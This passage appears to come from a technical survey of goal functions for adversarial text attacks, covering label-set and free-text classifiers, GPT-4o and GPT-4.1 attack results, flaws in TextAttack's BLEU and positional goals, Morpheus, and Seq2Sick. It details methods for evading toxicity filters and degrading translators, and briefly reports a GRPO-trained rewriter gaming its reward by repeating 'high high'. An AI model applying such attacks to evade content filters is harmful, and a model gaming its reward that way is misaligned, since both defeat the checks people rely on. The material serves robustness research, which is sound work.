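"Set changed" is very easy to satisfy, since it treats losing "love" and gaining "surprise" the same as replacing every label with "anger". "Nothing shared" accepts only the last output. Both scores stay the same until the attack succeeds. The graded measures can guide a search even without probabilities, because the search can keep the edit that removed "love" and go on to attack "joy". Their scores change in coarse steps, though, and for a text with one label the share lost is either 0 or 1.

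*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* averages the share of original labels lost over all *n* texts to get its success measure for label sets:

LI-ASR = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |original ∩ new| / |original|.

The name stands for "label intersection attack success rate", but it isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because a value of 50% could mean that half the texts lost all their labels or that every text lost half of them. The measure also ignores added labels, so an attack that adds "anger" to {joy, love} scores 0. F1 accounts for both lost and added labels. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of labels after the attack that were in the original set) and recall (the share of original labels that remain). *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) uses F1 to grade emotion recognisers against correct labels, and an attacker could use one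 minus F1 as a score.

An attack on a model that returns several labels can aim to remove a label or add one. *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification* (Qaraei and Babbar, 2021) studies models that choose a few tags from more than 10,000. An untargeted attack in this paper succeeds if it removes at least one correct tag from the model's top *k*. A targeted attack removes chosen correct tags or inserts chosen wrong ones. Removing tags was much easier than inserting them, particularly for tags with few training examples. In an article about Gregg shorthand, replacing "executives" with "companies" moved the tag "shorthand" from fifth place to seventh. The search for these changes uses the model's score for each tag, but checking whether an attack succeeded requires only the list of tags.

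An attack on a content filter can greatly change the set of predicted labels and still fail. If a comment goes from {insult, threat} to {threat}, it has lost half its labels, but the filter still catches it. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if the model predicts "benign" and no toxic labels. Its score adds the probability of "benign" to one minus the probability of each toxic label, converting each logit to a probability separately instead of applying softmax. If the model returned only labels, the same sum would be the number of labels that already match the attacker's goal, from 0 to 6 for a model with six labels.

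### When the label can be any word

A language model used as a classifier writes its label as text, so it can write one that isn't on the list of allowed labels. Asked to choose among sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, it may answer "happy". If its answer to the original text was "joy", a test that only checks whether the two strings differ counts the attack as a success, although both words indicate the same emotion.

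Invalid answers can be rare. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters invented labels for 100 of 39,172 test examples, or 0.26%. Most of these labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue". In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), 1.51% of answers contained no usable label. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found invalid answers more common among smaller models and when the prompt lacked the model's usual chat format.

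An attack, however, can try many versions of each text and stop at the first that meets the goal. If each version independently had a 0.26% chance of getting an invented label, about 12% of texts would get at least one in 50 versions. The rate might well be higher for edited texts, since they are more unusual than the ones in these tests.

Researchers who evaluate language models handle this in several ways. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves unusable answers out of its scores. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) accepts synonyms of the allowed labels and treats anything else as invalid. *OV-MER* (2024) groups free emotion labels before comparing them, using either a language model or an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around basic ones. A goal function could use any of these methods. With a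 grouping function *G*, the success test becomes *G*(*F*(*x*′)) ≠ *G*(*F*(*x*)), so a change from "joy" to "happy" no longer counts as a success if *G* puts both labels in the same group.

The choice of groups can make a noticeable difference. *DRAGON* (2026), which classifies software repositories, found that 14% to 16.4% of its apparent errors were confusions between near-synonyms, if label pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5 count as equivalent. Unusable answers need their own category. A program that expects one of six emotion labels may fail if it gets a paragraph of explanation instead. In that case, the attack has done damage without making the model mislabel the emotion.

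### Coarse classes and a substitute classifier

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* deals with label sets and free-text labels by turning both into a small number of fixed classes. Its method has six steps:

1. Send the victim model 50 texts and record whatever labels it returns.
2. Convert each text and its labels into vectors with a pretrained language model, and join the two vectors.
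3. Cluster the results into three groups, which serve as coarse classes.
4. Train a substitute classifier to predict a text's group from the text alone.
5. For each text under attack, find the farthest group, meaning the one whose average text vector is least similar to the vector of this text.
6. Replace words with synonyms that raise the substitute's probability for the farthest group. Stop when the substitute predicts a different group or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

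The attack uses the confidence goal again, but the probabilities now come from a substitute model that the attacker owns and can query freely. The score is targeted because it measures progress towards the farthest group, but the search stops as soon as the substitute predicts any new group. The attacker then sends the finished text to the victim model. The paper counts this as one query per text, which leaves out the 50 queries in the first step. Including them raises the average to 1.05 queries per text for 1,000 texts and to six for ten texts.

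In the paper, an attack on a language model succeeds if the new label differs from the old one. With five candidates, it succeeds if any of them changes the label. The table shows the success rates on Emotion, a set of Twitter messages with six labels, and SST5, a set of film reviews with five sentiment grades. The last column gives the paper's own results for the confidence-elicitation attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

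| Victim model and dataset | One candidate | Five candidates | Confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (17) |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12) |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15) |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16) |

The paper's headline figure of 50.81% is the single-candidate result for GPT-4.1 on SST5. Against three multi-label emotion taggers, the attack with one candidate removed 41.6% to 52.9% of the original labels on Emotion, while other hard-label attacks removed at most 28.2%. On SST5, it removed 29.3% to 46.1%, while the others removed at most 24.5%.

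The groups guide the search but aren't used to judge success, so a change between synonyms, such as "joy" to "happy", counts as a success. So does a change from "positive" to "very positive" on SST5, which is a small disagreement even between people. Allowing five candidates gives the attack five chances to produce such a change. The success rates are therefore upper limits on how often the attack caused a real error.

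Comparing groups instead of labels would remove many of these doubtful successes, but it would also hide real errors. If the three groups were positive, neutral and negative, an attack that changed "fear" to "anger" would count as a failure, although the difference could matter a great deal to a service that looks for people in distress. The groups may not follow sentiment, because the clustering uses the vector of the whole text as well as the vector of its labels, so it could sort messages by topic. It would be safer to report the share of changes between groups separately from the share within a group.

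The paper's tests raise some doubt about whether the groups capture broad meaning. Success rates stayed between 40% and 50% whichever vectors the researchers used, including one-hot vectors, which carry no information about similarity in meaning. The substitute also gets very little training, with only six updates from three passes over 50 texts in batches of 32. Using four groups instead of two raised the average success rate on language models from 38.0% to 50.4%, but similarity to the original text fell from 0.976 to 0.947, so part of the gain may come from heavier edits.

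Some parts of the method clearly help. Removing the farthest-group target lowered the average success rate on Emotion from 45.5% to 37.1%. Replacing the clustered substitute with another multi-label model trained on the same data as the victim lowered the average share of labels removed by 26 points. For language models, the replacement was Claude, and success fell by 23 points. That comparison is harder to interpret because Claude doesn't return class probabilities, so the attack may have lost its score as well as its groups.

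## Goals that make generated text differ from a reference

A translator or a summariser can return almost any string, and two good translations of the same sentence may have few words in common. A changed output is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a changed class. The simplest goals for these models measure how far the output is from a reference output. They need only the finished text, so an attacker can use them against an online translation service that returns nothing else. TextAttack has three such goals: one uses BLEU, one counts changed characters, and one compares the words at each position. All three use the target string that the user supplies with each text as the reference.

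### How the three goals work

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a way to rate translation systems. For each length *n* from one to four words, it uses the precision *p*ₙ, which is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it. Without this rule, the output "the the the the the the the" would get a perfect *p*₁ against "the cat is on the mat". With it, *p*₁ is 2/7. The four precisions then go into the formula

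BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, stops a very short output from scoring well just because its few words are right. It is 1 if *c* ≥ *r* and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *c* is the number of words in the output and *r* is the number in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the attacked model returns "yes the cat sat on the mat". Six of the output's seven words match the reference, as do five of its six two-word sequences, four of its five three-word sequences and three of its four four-word sequences. The product of these precisions is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81. The output is longer than the reference, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty, and 1 − BLEU is 0.19.

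TextAttack uses 1 − BLEU as the score, and the attack succeeds when BLEU is at or below a target, which is 0 by default. However, its code mistakenly swaps the two texts, so it treats the model's output as the reference and the reference as the output. In the example, every word sequence in the six-word text also occurs in the seven-word one, so all four precisions are 1. The brevity penalty is *e*^(1 − 7/6) = 0.85, which makes the score 0.15 instead of 0.19. The swap changes BLEU more when the texts differ greatly in length. If a translation matches a 60-word reference exactly but stops after 20 words, its BLEU is 0.14 by the standard formula and 0.32 by TextAttack's.

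The second goal uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Adding "yes" and a space takes four insertions, so the distance is 4. In TextAttack, an attack with this goal can succeed only if the user sets a target distance. (The library returns the distance as a negative number, which matters once a search tries to raise it.)

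The third goal compares the first word of the output with the first word of the reference, the second with the second, and so on. Its score in TextAttack is

number of positions where the words differ / number of words in the reference,

and the attack succeeds only at exactly 1. The goal comes from Seq2Sick, which pursued it through the generator's word scores. In the example, "yes" pushes every other word one place to the right. All six positions now differ, and the attack succeeds completely, although the output contains the whole reference in its original order.

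The table applies the three goals, as TextAttack computes them, to several outputs with the same reference.

| Output | 1 − BLEU | Edit distance | Positional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes the cat sat on the mat | 0.15 | 4 | 1.00 |
| the dog sat on the mat | 0.46 | 3 | 0.17 |
| the cat sat on | 0.49 | 8 | 0 |
| on the mat sat the cat | 1.00 | 8 | 0.83 |
| a dog ran | 1.00 | 17 | 0.50 |
| (empty) | 1.00 | 22 | 0 |

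Which output counts as worst depends on the goal. The output with the added "yes" is the only one that meets the positional goal, but it has the lowest score on 1 − BLEU. The empty output has the lowest possible BLEU and the largest edit distance in the table, but it ties with a perfect translation on positional difference. The output with the wrong animal has the smallest edit distance of the six.

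Edit distance changes gradually as the text changes, and it doesn't require dividing the text into words, so it is easier to apply to languages written without spaces. Its main weakness is that it grows with the length of the text. A target of 20 characters would require rewriting most of "the cat sat on the mat", but a model could reach it in a long summary by replacing a few words with synonyms. A fixed target therefore sets a different standard for texts of different lengths. Dividing by the length of the reference would help, but the user would have to add that step.

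### How length distorts the positional goal

The positional goal compares words up to the end of the shorter text but divides the number of mismatches by the length of the reference. If the output has *m* words and the reference has *n*, with *m* < *n*, the score can't exceed *m*/*n*. An eleven-word output with every word wrong scores 0.92 against a twelve-word reference and fails. The attack can succeed only if the output is at least as long as the reference.

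This rules out omissions, which are among the more harmful errors a generator can make. If a translation of a medicine label should read "Take two tablets daily, never with alcohol" and the attacked model stops after "daily", the score is 0. The search would favor an edit that made the model change "two" to "three" or "daily" to "each day" over the edit that caused the omission.

Hugging Face models have a default limit of 20 tokens, which can make a BLEU attack look successful but can prevent an attack with this goal from succeeding. An output of about 20 words can't score above one third against a sixty-word reference, which is too low for the attack to succeed. A user who compared the two goals on long texts could therefore get opposite results for reasons unrelated to the edits.

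Extra words at the start cause the reverse problem. If a chat model opens its translation with "Sure", every later word shifts by one place, which is usually enough for the output to count as a full success. If the model does this regularly, TextAttack could skip most of the dataset because the unedited texts would already pass the success test.

Word-level edit distance would be fairer because it aligns the two texts before comparing them, so an inserted word counts as one difference. Dividing it by the number of words in the longer text would give 1/7 for the added "yes", 1/3 for "the cat sat on" and 1 for an empty output.

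### Where BLEU drops to zero

BLEU multiplies its four precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. The output "the dog sat on the mat" shares one four-word sequence with the reference, "sat on the mat", and has a BLEU of 0.54. If the model also changes "sat" to "lay", no four-word sequence matches and BLEU falls to zero, although four of the six words still match the reference in the same positions.

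TextAttack computes BLEU with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. When a precision is zero, the code in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, replaces it with the smallest number that the computer normally stores, about 2 × 10^−308. One such precision reduces BLEU to roughly 10^−77, well within the tolerance of 10^−10 that TextAttack allows above its target. With the default target of zero, the attack therefore succeeds once the output and the reference have no four-word sequence in common.

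An ordinary attack stops there, so it never has to search where the score is flat. But if several edits pass in the same round, they tie, even if one produces nonsense and another produces "on the mat sat the cat". The flat score is a bigger problem for a user who declares the goal "maximizable" to find the worst output the model can produce. After this point, nearly every change scores exactly 1, so the score can't guide the search unless an edit brings back a four-word match.

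BLEU has a related fault with short texts. A three-word output contains no four-word sequences, so NLTK's code counts its four-word precision as zero and gives it a BLEU of about 10^−77, even if it is identical to the reference. NLTK's auto_reweigh option ignores sequence lengths that the text is too short to contain, which would raise this score to 1. The option is off by default, and TextAttack doesn't turn it on.

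This affects which texts TextAttack attacks. If the model translates "Hello, everyone" into French as "Bonjour à tous" and the reference is the same, the unedited text already passes the success test, so TextAttack skips it. It also skips every text whose reference has fewer than four words, and any longer one that the model translates well but in different words. The success rate therefore covers only texts for which the model's original output was close to the reference. If the user turns skipping off, the other texts count as successes without any edits.

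Using the model's own original output as the reference would solve most of this problem, because BLEU would then start at 1 for every text of four words or more. It wouldn't help with shorter texts.

### Smoothing

In *A weird edge case for bleu scoring*, a GitHub discussion of NLTK's code, a maintainer points out that unsmoothed BLEU was never meant for single sentences. BLEU's inventors applied it to whole test sets, adding up the matches across all sentences before dividing, and a test set almost always contains at least one four-word match. For short sentences or loose translations, the maintainer advises always using smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive one.

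The BLEU score depends on the value that replaces a zero count. For "the dog lay on the mat", NLTK's simplest smoothing method adds 0.1 to the zero count and gives a BLEU of 0.22. The default method in *bleu.py* from sacrebleu, another common BLEU library, treats the missing matches as half a match and gives 0.32. With either method, a search could distinguish this output from a worse one.

Smoothing doesn't always correct the scores of short texts. NLTK's simplest smoothing method gives an unchanged three-word output a BLEU of 0.56 instead of 1. In sacrebleu, the same output scores 0 even with smoothing, because the calculation stops when there are no sequences of the required length. A separate option corrects this but is off by default. The library logs a warning that recommends the option when someone scores a single sentence without it.

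The GitHub discussion began because an earlier version of NLTK left zero precisions out of the product. An output with no match at some length could therefore score higher than one with a few matches. Under that version, "On the mat sat the cat" would have had a BLEU of 0.62 instead of about 0. TextAttack's default target would also have been much harder to reach, because BLEU was zero only if the two texts had no word in common. The same attack's success rate can therefore depend on which version of NLTK is installed.

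### Blindness to meaning

None of the three goals has any information about what the words mean. Take the reference "the patient should take the drug with food every morning" and these two outputs:

- "the patient should not take the drug with food every morning"
- "every morning the patient ought to have this medicine with a meal"

The first reverses the instruction. Its BLEU is 0.70 by the standard formula (0.71 by TextAttack's), because ten of its eleven words and four of its eight four-word sequences match the reference. Its edit distance is only 4. It scores 0.7 on the positional goal, but only because "not" shifts the words after it. Adding "please" in the same place would give the same score.

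The second output is a faithful paraphrase, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is about zero. Its edit distance is also much larger than 4. Under the default BLEU goal, the paraphrase counts as a successful attack and the reversed instruction as a failure. A search that had found both would keep the paraphrase, so an attacker who relies on the score can miss the errors that matter most. Edit distance is especially poor at detecting changed numbers, since changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg takes one character.

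Smoothing wouldn't reverse this order, because the paraphrase would still have far fewer matches. Extra references would help more, because BLEU counts a sequence as a match if it occurs in any reference. A second reference with "medicine" and "a meal" would raise the paraphrase's score, but TextAttack supplies only one reference. Even with many references, the sentence with "not" would keep its high BLEU score.

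### Morpheus

TextAttack's documentation traces the BLEU goal to Morpheus, an attack from *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines whether language systems work for people who speak English as a second language or in a dialect with different grammar. Morpheus changes only the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" becomes "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The attack goes through the sentence word by word and keeps the form of each word that degrades the model's output most. If it reaches the end without causing complete failure, it tries again from the last word to the first.

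When the attack can read the victim model's logits, the most harmful edit is the one that most increases the model's loss, a measure of its error. For translation, Tan and colleagues measured harm with BLEU instead, without using logits. They warn that a metric used this way must not be too flat. In question answering, for example, exact match and F1 stay at 1 for most edits and drop sharply for a few, so they give a greedy search little guidance. Unsmoothed BLEU has a similar problem at low scores, but they used sacrebleu, which smooths by default.

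They attacked two English-to-French systems on 3,003 news sentences. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and includes a comparison in which they changed the inflections at random.

| Model | Unedited | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 |
| Transformer-big | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

Morpheus cut BLEU by 57.6% on ConvS2S and 52.3% on Transformer-big. The paper gives 56.25% for Transformer-big, but that doesn't match its own scores. Random inflections caused a little over half of each drop, so BLEU was useful for guiding the search, but much of the damage came from the kind of edit.

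In a sentence about an air strike on the Syrian port of Latakia, changing "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" made the translation model Transformer-big return an unrelated sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Adversarial edits also made the model return the English text untranslated for about 1.4% of the test set, compared with 3% for ConvS2S.

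Tan and colleagues also tried chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. The overall results were similar, but the search with chrF found more edits that produced random sentences about Sarkozy, possibly because wrong word endings lower chrF much less than BLEU, while an unrelated sentence still lowers chrF a great deal. A search guided by chrF would then be less likely to stop at edits that only produce wrong endings.

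Comparing the translation of an edited sentence with the original correct translation is fair only if the edit kept the sentence's meaning. Tan and colleagues gave crowd workers 130 edited sentences from the translation set that had each lowered BLEU by more than 15 points. In about 94% of the ratings, the workers thought it at least somewhat likely that the edited and original sentences had the same meaning. Among native speakers of American English, the figure was 89%.

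Morpheus stops early if the metric reaches 0, and TextAttack's goal has the same default target, but the target is much easier to reach in TextAttack. With sacrebleu's current defaults, BLEU is exactly 0 for a text of normal length only if the output and the reference share no words. In TextAttack, it is 0 if they share no four-word sequence. TextAttack could therefore count an attack as a success when the output is still far from what Tan and colleagues called model failure.

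### Similarity from a learned model

Newer attacks often replace word matching with a model that estimates similarity in meaning, although string metrics are still used. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* extends its clustering attack to translation by treating translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. It reports the results as relative falls in BLEU and chrF, which are up to 0.64 and 0.62 larger, respectively, than those from the best earlier attacks.

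BERTScore is a common learned alternative. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how far a model's description of an edited image is from its description of the original image. The language model RoBERTa-large first turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the token's context. BERTScore then finds the cosine similarity between each token in the new output and the closest token in the reference, and averages these similarities to get the precision. Doing the same from the reference to the output gives the recall, and an F1 score combines the two.

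A goal function could use 1 − F1 as its score. "Medicine" would then get substantial credit as a match for "drug", so the paraphrase about the patient would no longer be scored as a total failure. F1 also changes gradually instead of dropping suddenly when the last four-word match disappears, and an unchanged three-word output gets an F1 of 1.

Negation remains a problem for BERTScore. When the model adds "not", every token in the reference still has a close counterpart in the output, so recall should stay high, and precision includes only one poor match out of eleven or so. The added word also changes the other tokens' vectors, but probably too little to separate a reversed instruction from a harmless addition. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) raises the same concern about antonyms. BERT has limited knowledge of which words are opposites, so an edit that replaces an adjective with its antonym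 could pass a check based on BERTScore. The paper considers whether an edited *input* keeps its meaning, where this mistake would let a bad edit through. In a goal function, it would make the search miss a damaging output.

That paper also uses a language model to rate similarity, and the attacker can adapt the prompt to their purpose. For example, the attacker could instruct the model to treat a changed dose or a missing "not" as a major difference. This requires another model call for every candidate, and the scores would depend on the wording of the prompt.

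The vision-language paper pairs BERTScore with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the output is "the cat sat on", that sequence covers four of the six words in the reference, so recall is 0.67. ROUGE-L therefore catches omissions that the positional goal misses. It doesn't detect negation, because the added "not" leaves all ten words of the reference in order and recall stays at 1.

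A learned score also needs a threshold, since two texts with the same meaning rarely get a similarity of exactly 1. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets its thresholds using paraphrases. The attacker alters speech so that the translation expresses a chosen message. ChatGPT-4 wrote six paraphrases of each message, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you". The researchers compared each paraphrase with the original message using the similarity between BERT sentence vectors and a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They took the lowest value on each measure as its threshold.

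An untargeted attack could reverse this and succeed only when the output is less similar to the reference than every paraphrase is. That would stop most faithful rewordings from counting as successes, but a single loose paraphrase would lower the threshold and make success harder. The second measure is more promising for negation, since "the patient should not take the drug" contradicts "the patient should take the drug" even though their vectors may be close.

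### Scoring a translation without a reference

Quality estimation goes a step further and removes the reference output. A quality-estimation model reads a source text and its translation and predicts how good the translation is. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, use one called CometKiwi to train Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite English texts so that they become harder to translate. For an original text *x* and a rewrite *y*, the main part of the reward is

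5 × (*Q*(*x*) − *Q*(*y*)), limited to the range −2 to 2,

where *Q* is the predicted quality of the translation. The training method, GRPO, generates several rewrites of each text and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

A fixed reference translation is no longer correct if an edit changes the meaning of the source. Quality estimation avoids this problem by comparing each translation with the text the model actually received. The rewrites can therefore be much freer than ordinary adversarial examples, and many would exceed the limits on word changes that other attacks impose.

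Zogaj and colleagues still needed constraints, mainly to stop the rewriting model from earning reward in degenerate ways, so they added terms for length, grammar and similarity to the original. The similarity term is +0.5 when similarity is at least 0.70 and -0.5 when it is lower. After weighting, falling below the threshold lowers the reward by 0.8, as much as the rewrite would gain from lowering the quality score by 0.16. An earlier version kept raising the reward as similarity approached 1, which encouraged tiny edits, and training broke down sooner.

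Four versions of the rewriting model were trained. Three used CometKiwi, with Italian translations from the NLLB system, the Helsinki system or both. The fourth used Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source text alone. The table gives results on WMT25, a set of test texts for translation systems. Lower numbers mean harder texts.

| Texts | Sentinel score | Average CometKiwi score |
|---|---|---|
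| Original | −1.56 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten without training | −1.62 | 0.64 |
| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 |
| Trained on CometKiwi, NLLB only | −1.97 | 0.52 |
| Trained on CometKiwi, Helsinki only | −1.91 | 0.52 |
| Trained on CometKiwi, both systems | −1.95 | 0.48 |

The version trained on Sentinel got the best result on Sentinel but made the texts slightly easier according to CometKiwi. It had learned what Sentinel scores as difficult, which didn't make the two systems translate worse. Training on CometKiwi also made the texts harder according to Sentinel, and averaging over two translation systems worked better than using either one. But CometKiwi supplied both the reward and the final score, so the fall from 0.63 to 0.48 could partly reflect flaws in how CometKiwi scores translations.

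A human evaluation reduces that doubt. It used translations into German, a language not used in training, and found that the rewrites substantially lowered translation quality. It also showed that a learned judge can be wrong about naturalness. A language model had rated the rewrites more natural than the original texts, at 87 against 82 out of 100, but the human raters found them moderately less natural.

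The reward became less reliable as training went on. After 2,000 steps, the most common word pairs in the rewrites included "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", idioms that a translation system might well translate literally. After 3,500 steps, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times, while the most common pair in the original texts appeared 29 times. The model was repeating the phrase because it earned a high reward. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used grammar, naturalness and repeated word pairs, along with the quality score, to choose an earlier version of the model.

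## Goals set on a generator's word scores

BLEU and edit distance can change only when the output text changes, so neither reflects an edit that merely brings a translator closer to writing a different word. An attacker who can read the model's logits can detect that progress. A generator writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. In greedy decoding, the simplest method, it writes the token with the highest logit. Each output position is then a classification with the vocabulary as its classes, so the margin for classifiers applies directly.

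*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) sets two goals on a generator's word scores. One is to change every word of the output, and the other is to make chosen keywords appear in it. The attack uses gradients to move the vectors that represent the input words, with a penalty for changing many words. After every step, it replaces each moved vector with that of a real word. When the researchers made this replacement only once, at the end, the keyword attack failed on all 100 texts they tried.

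### Changing every word

Let *s*ₜ be the word at position *t* of the original output, which has *M* words, and let *z*ₜ(*y*) be the logit of word *y* at that position after the edit. The goal is that the original word should not lead at any position:

*z*ₜ(*s*ₜ) < max over *y* ≠ *s*ₜ of *z*ₜ(*y*), for every *t* from 1 to *M*.

Subtracting the right side from the left gives *d*ₜ, the original word's lead over its best rival, which has to be negative everywhere. The search lowers the loss

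*L* = Σ max(−ε, *d*ₜ),

where the sum runs over all *M* positions and ε is a margin of zero or more.

The floor at −ε keeps the search from wasting effort on words that have already changed. Suppose the leads in a three-word output are −10, −1 and +2. Without the floor, they sum to −9, and the search could reduce that sum by lowering the first lead further. With ε = 1, the terms are −1, −1 and +2, and only the third can still fall.

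A larger ε makes the new words lead more clearly. Cheng and colleagues say that this raises the success rate but takes more iterations. It also means that a failed attack can again get a better loss than a successful one. With ε = 1, if the original words' leads are −5, −5 and +1, the loss is −1, although one word hasn't changed. If the leads are −0.2 at all three positions, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is worse, at −0.6. With ε = 0 the losses are 1 and 0, so the successful attack has the better loss.

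The paper's text describes the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but this equation only requires a different word at each position. Two of the paper's examples of success meet only the equation's requirement. One summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which keeps "a", "the" and "world" in new positions. Another changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river", which keeps "river". The paper's experiments and TextAttack's version of the goal both count success by position.

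### Making a keyword appear

For a keyword *k*, the loss is

*L* = min over *t* of max(−ε, max over *y* ≠ *k* of *z*ₜ(*y*) − *z*ₜ(*k*)).

The inner difference is how far the keyword's score falls below the highest score of any other word at position *t*. Taking the minimum over positions lets the keyword appear wherever it is easiest to insert.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the danger with the sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order". A correct German translation contains "hilft" (helps). Replacing it with "verhaftet" (arrests) would mean that the police are arresting the protesters. Suppose "verhaftet" scores 9 below the leading word at the first position, 3 below at the second, where "hilft" stands, and 7 below at the third. The loss is the smallest gap, 3, so the search works on the second position. The formula has no term for "hilft", so a translation with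 both verbs would also count as a success.

With several keywords, the loss adds up one such minimum for each, and two keywords can then compete for the same position. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which shares four authors with Seq2Sick, had already described this problem and its solution for Show-and-Fool, an attack on image captioning. In its example, "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words of a caption, which can start "A dog" or "A cat" but not both. If "dog" leads by 0.5 at that position and "cat" trails by 0.5, the two terms add up to 0, which makes the attack look almost finished.

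A mask removes the false progress by barring other keywords from a position once one keyword leads there. If the next best place for "cat" is the fifth word, where it trails by 4, the loss becomes −0.5 + 4 = 3.5, which better reflects how far the attack is from its goal.

As printed, the mask in *Seq2Sick* blocks the position for every keyword, including the one that already has the highest score there. "Dog" would then get no credit for the position it holds, and the loss would push the model to write it a second time. The printed version is probably a mistake, because in the paper's text the mask is for the "remaining keywords", and the 2017 formula exempts a keyword from its own mask.

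### What the attacks achieved

The 2018 experiments used LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have since largely replaced. The summariser took news text from three datasets, averaging 30 to 36 words, and the English-to-German translator took picture descriptions averaging 11.5 words. The table gives success rates, with the average number of input words changed in brackets.

| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 | Translation |
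|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every word | 86.0% (2.2) | 85.2% (2.9) | 84.2% (2.5) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 99.6% (2.3) | 99.6% (2.2) | 100% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 87.6% (5.6) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 38.3% (9.4) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |

In summarization, changing every word of the output usually took only two or three edits to the input. Inserting one keyword into the output was also easy, but inserting three was much harder, and the successful attacks made substantial edits. In translation, they replaced nearly half the words in the average sentence.

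Cheng and colleagues offer only weak evidence that the edited texts kept their meaning and structure. They checked meaning with a sentiment classifier, which gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 edited sentences. Sentiment is a poor check on news text, because an edit can change who did what without changing the sentiment. They checked structure with perplexity, which rose on DUC2003 from 102 to 160 with one target keyword and to 352 with two. This suggests that the two-keyword texts read very unnaturally. To insert "police arrest" into a summary, for example, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter".

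### How much of the robustness comes from the goal

Cheng and colleagues conclude that text generators are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They attribute this to text changing in whole words, which people notice, and to generators having an almost unlimited number of possible outputs.

The second reason depends heavily on the goal. For a generator, the closest equivalent of untargeted misclassification is any change to the output. The paper leaves this goal out as trivial, saying that Seq2Sick could easily reach 100%, and cites an earlier attack, HotFlip, that changed 98.8% of translations and 76.24% of summaries by editing one word. Changing every word is a far stricter goal. If an edit had an independent 98% chance of changing each word of an eight-word summary, it would change all eight only 85% of the time. Real positions aren't independent, since one inserted word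 can shift all the rest. Any change is too weak a goal for a fair comparison, because replacing "the" with "a" would satisfy it. But an 85% success rate on the strict goal doesn't show that generators resist attack better than classifiers do.

The keyword results also count against the second reason. Inserting one chosen word from a large vocabulary succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, although the attacker could try every position. Show-and-Fool used nearly the same keyword loss on a captioning model, which also outputs a sentence but takes an image as input. It succeeded on 97.1% of images with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three, and it produced an exact target caption for 95.8% of images. A large output space therefore didn't prevent precise attacks when the attacker could adjust the input smoothly.

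That comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues took each set of keywords from a caption the model had written for another image, so the words fitted together, while the Seq2Sick keywords were random. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty with three keywords came from the input. Text classifiers have the same kind of input, so this advantage isn't specific to generators.

The type of model matters too. Cheng and colleagues report that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer.

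### When an early word changes

Treating each position as a separate classification ignores where its logits come from. They depend on the input and on the words the model has already written, called the prefix. The probability of an output *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*_M for an input *x* is

*P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*_M | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_(M−1)).

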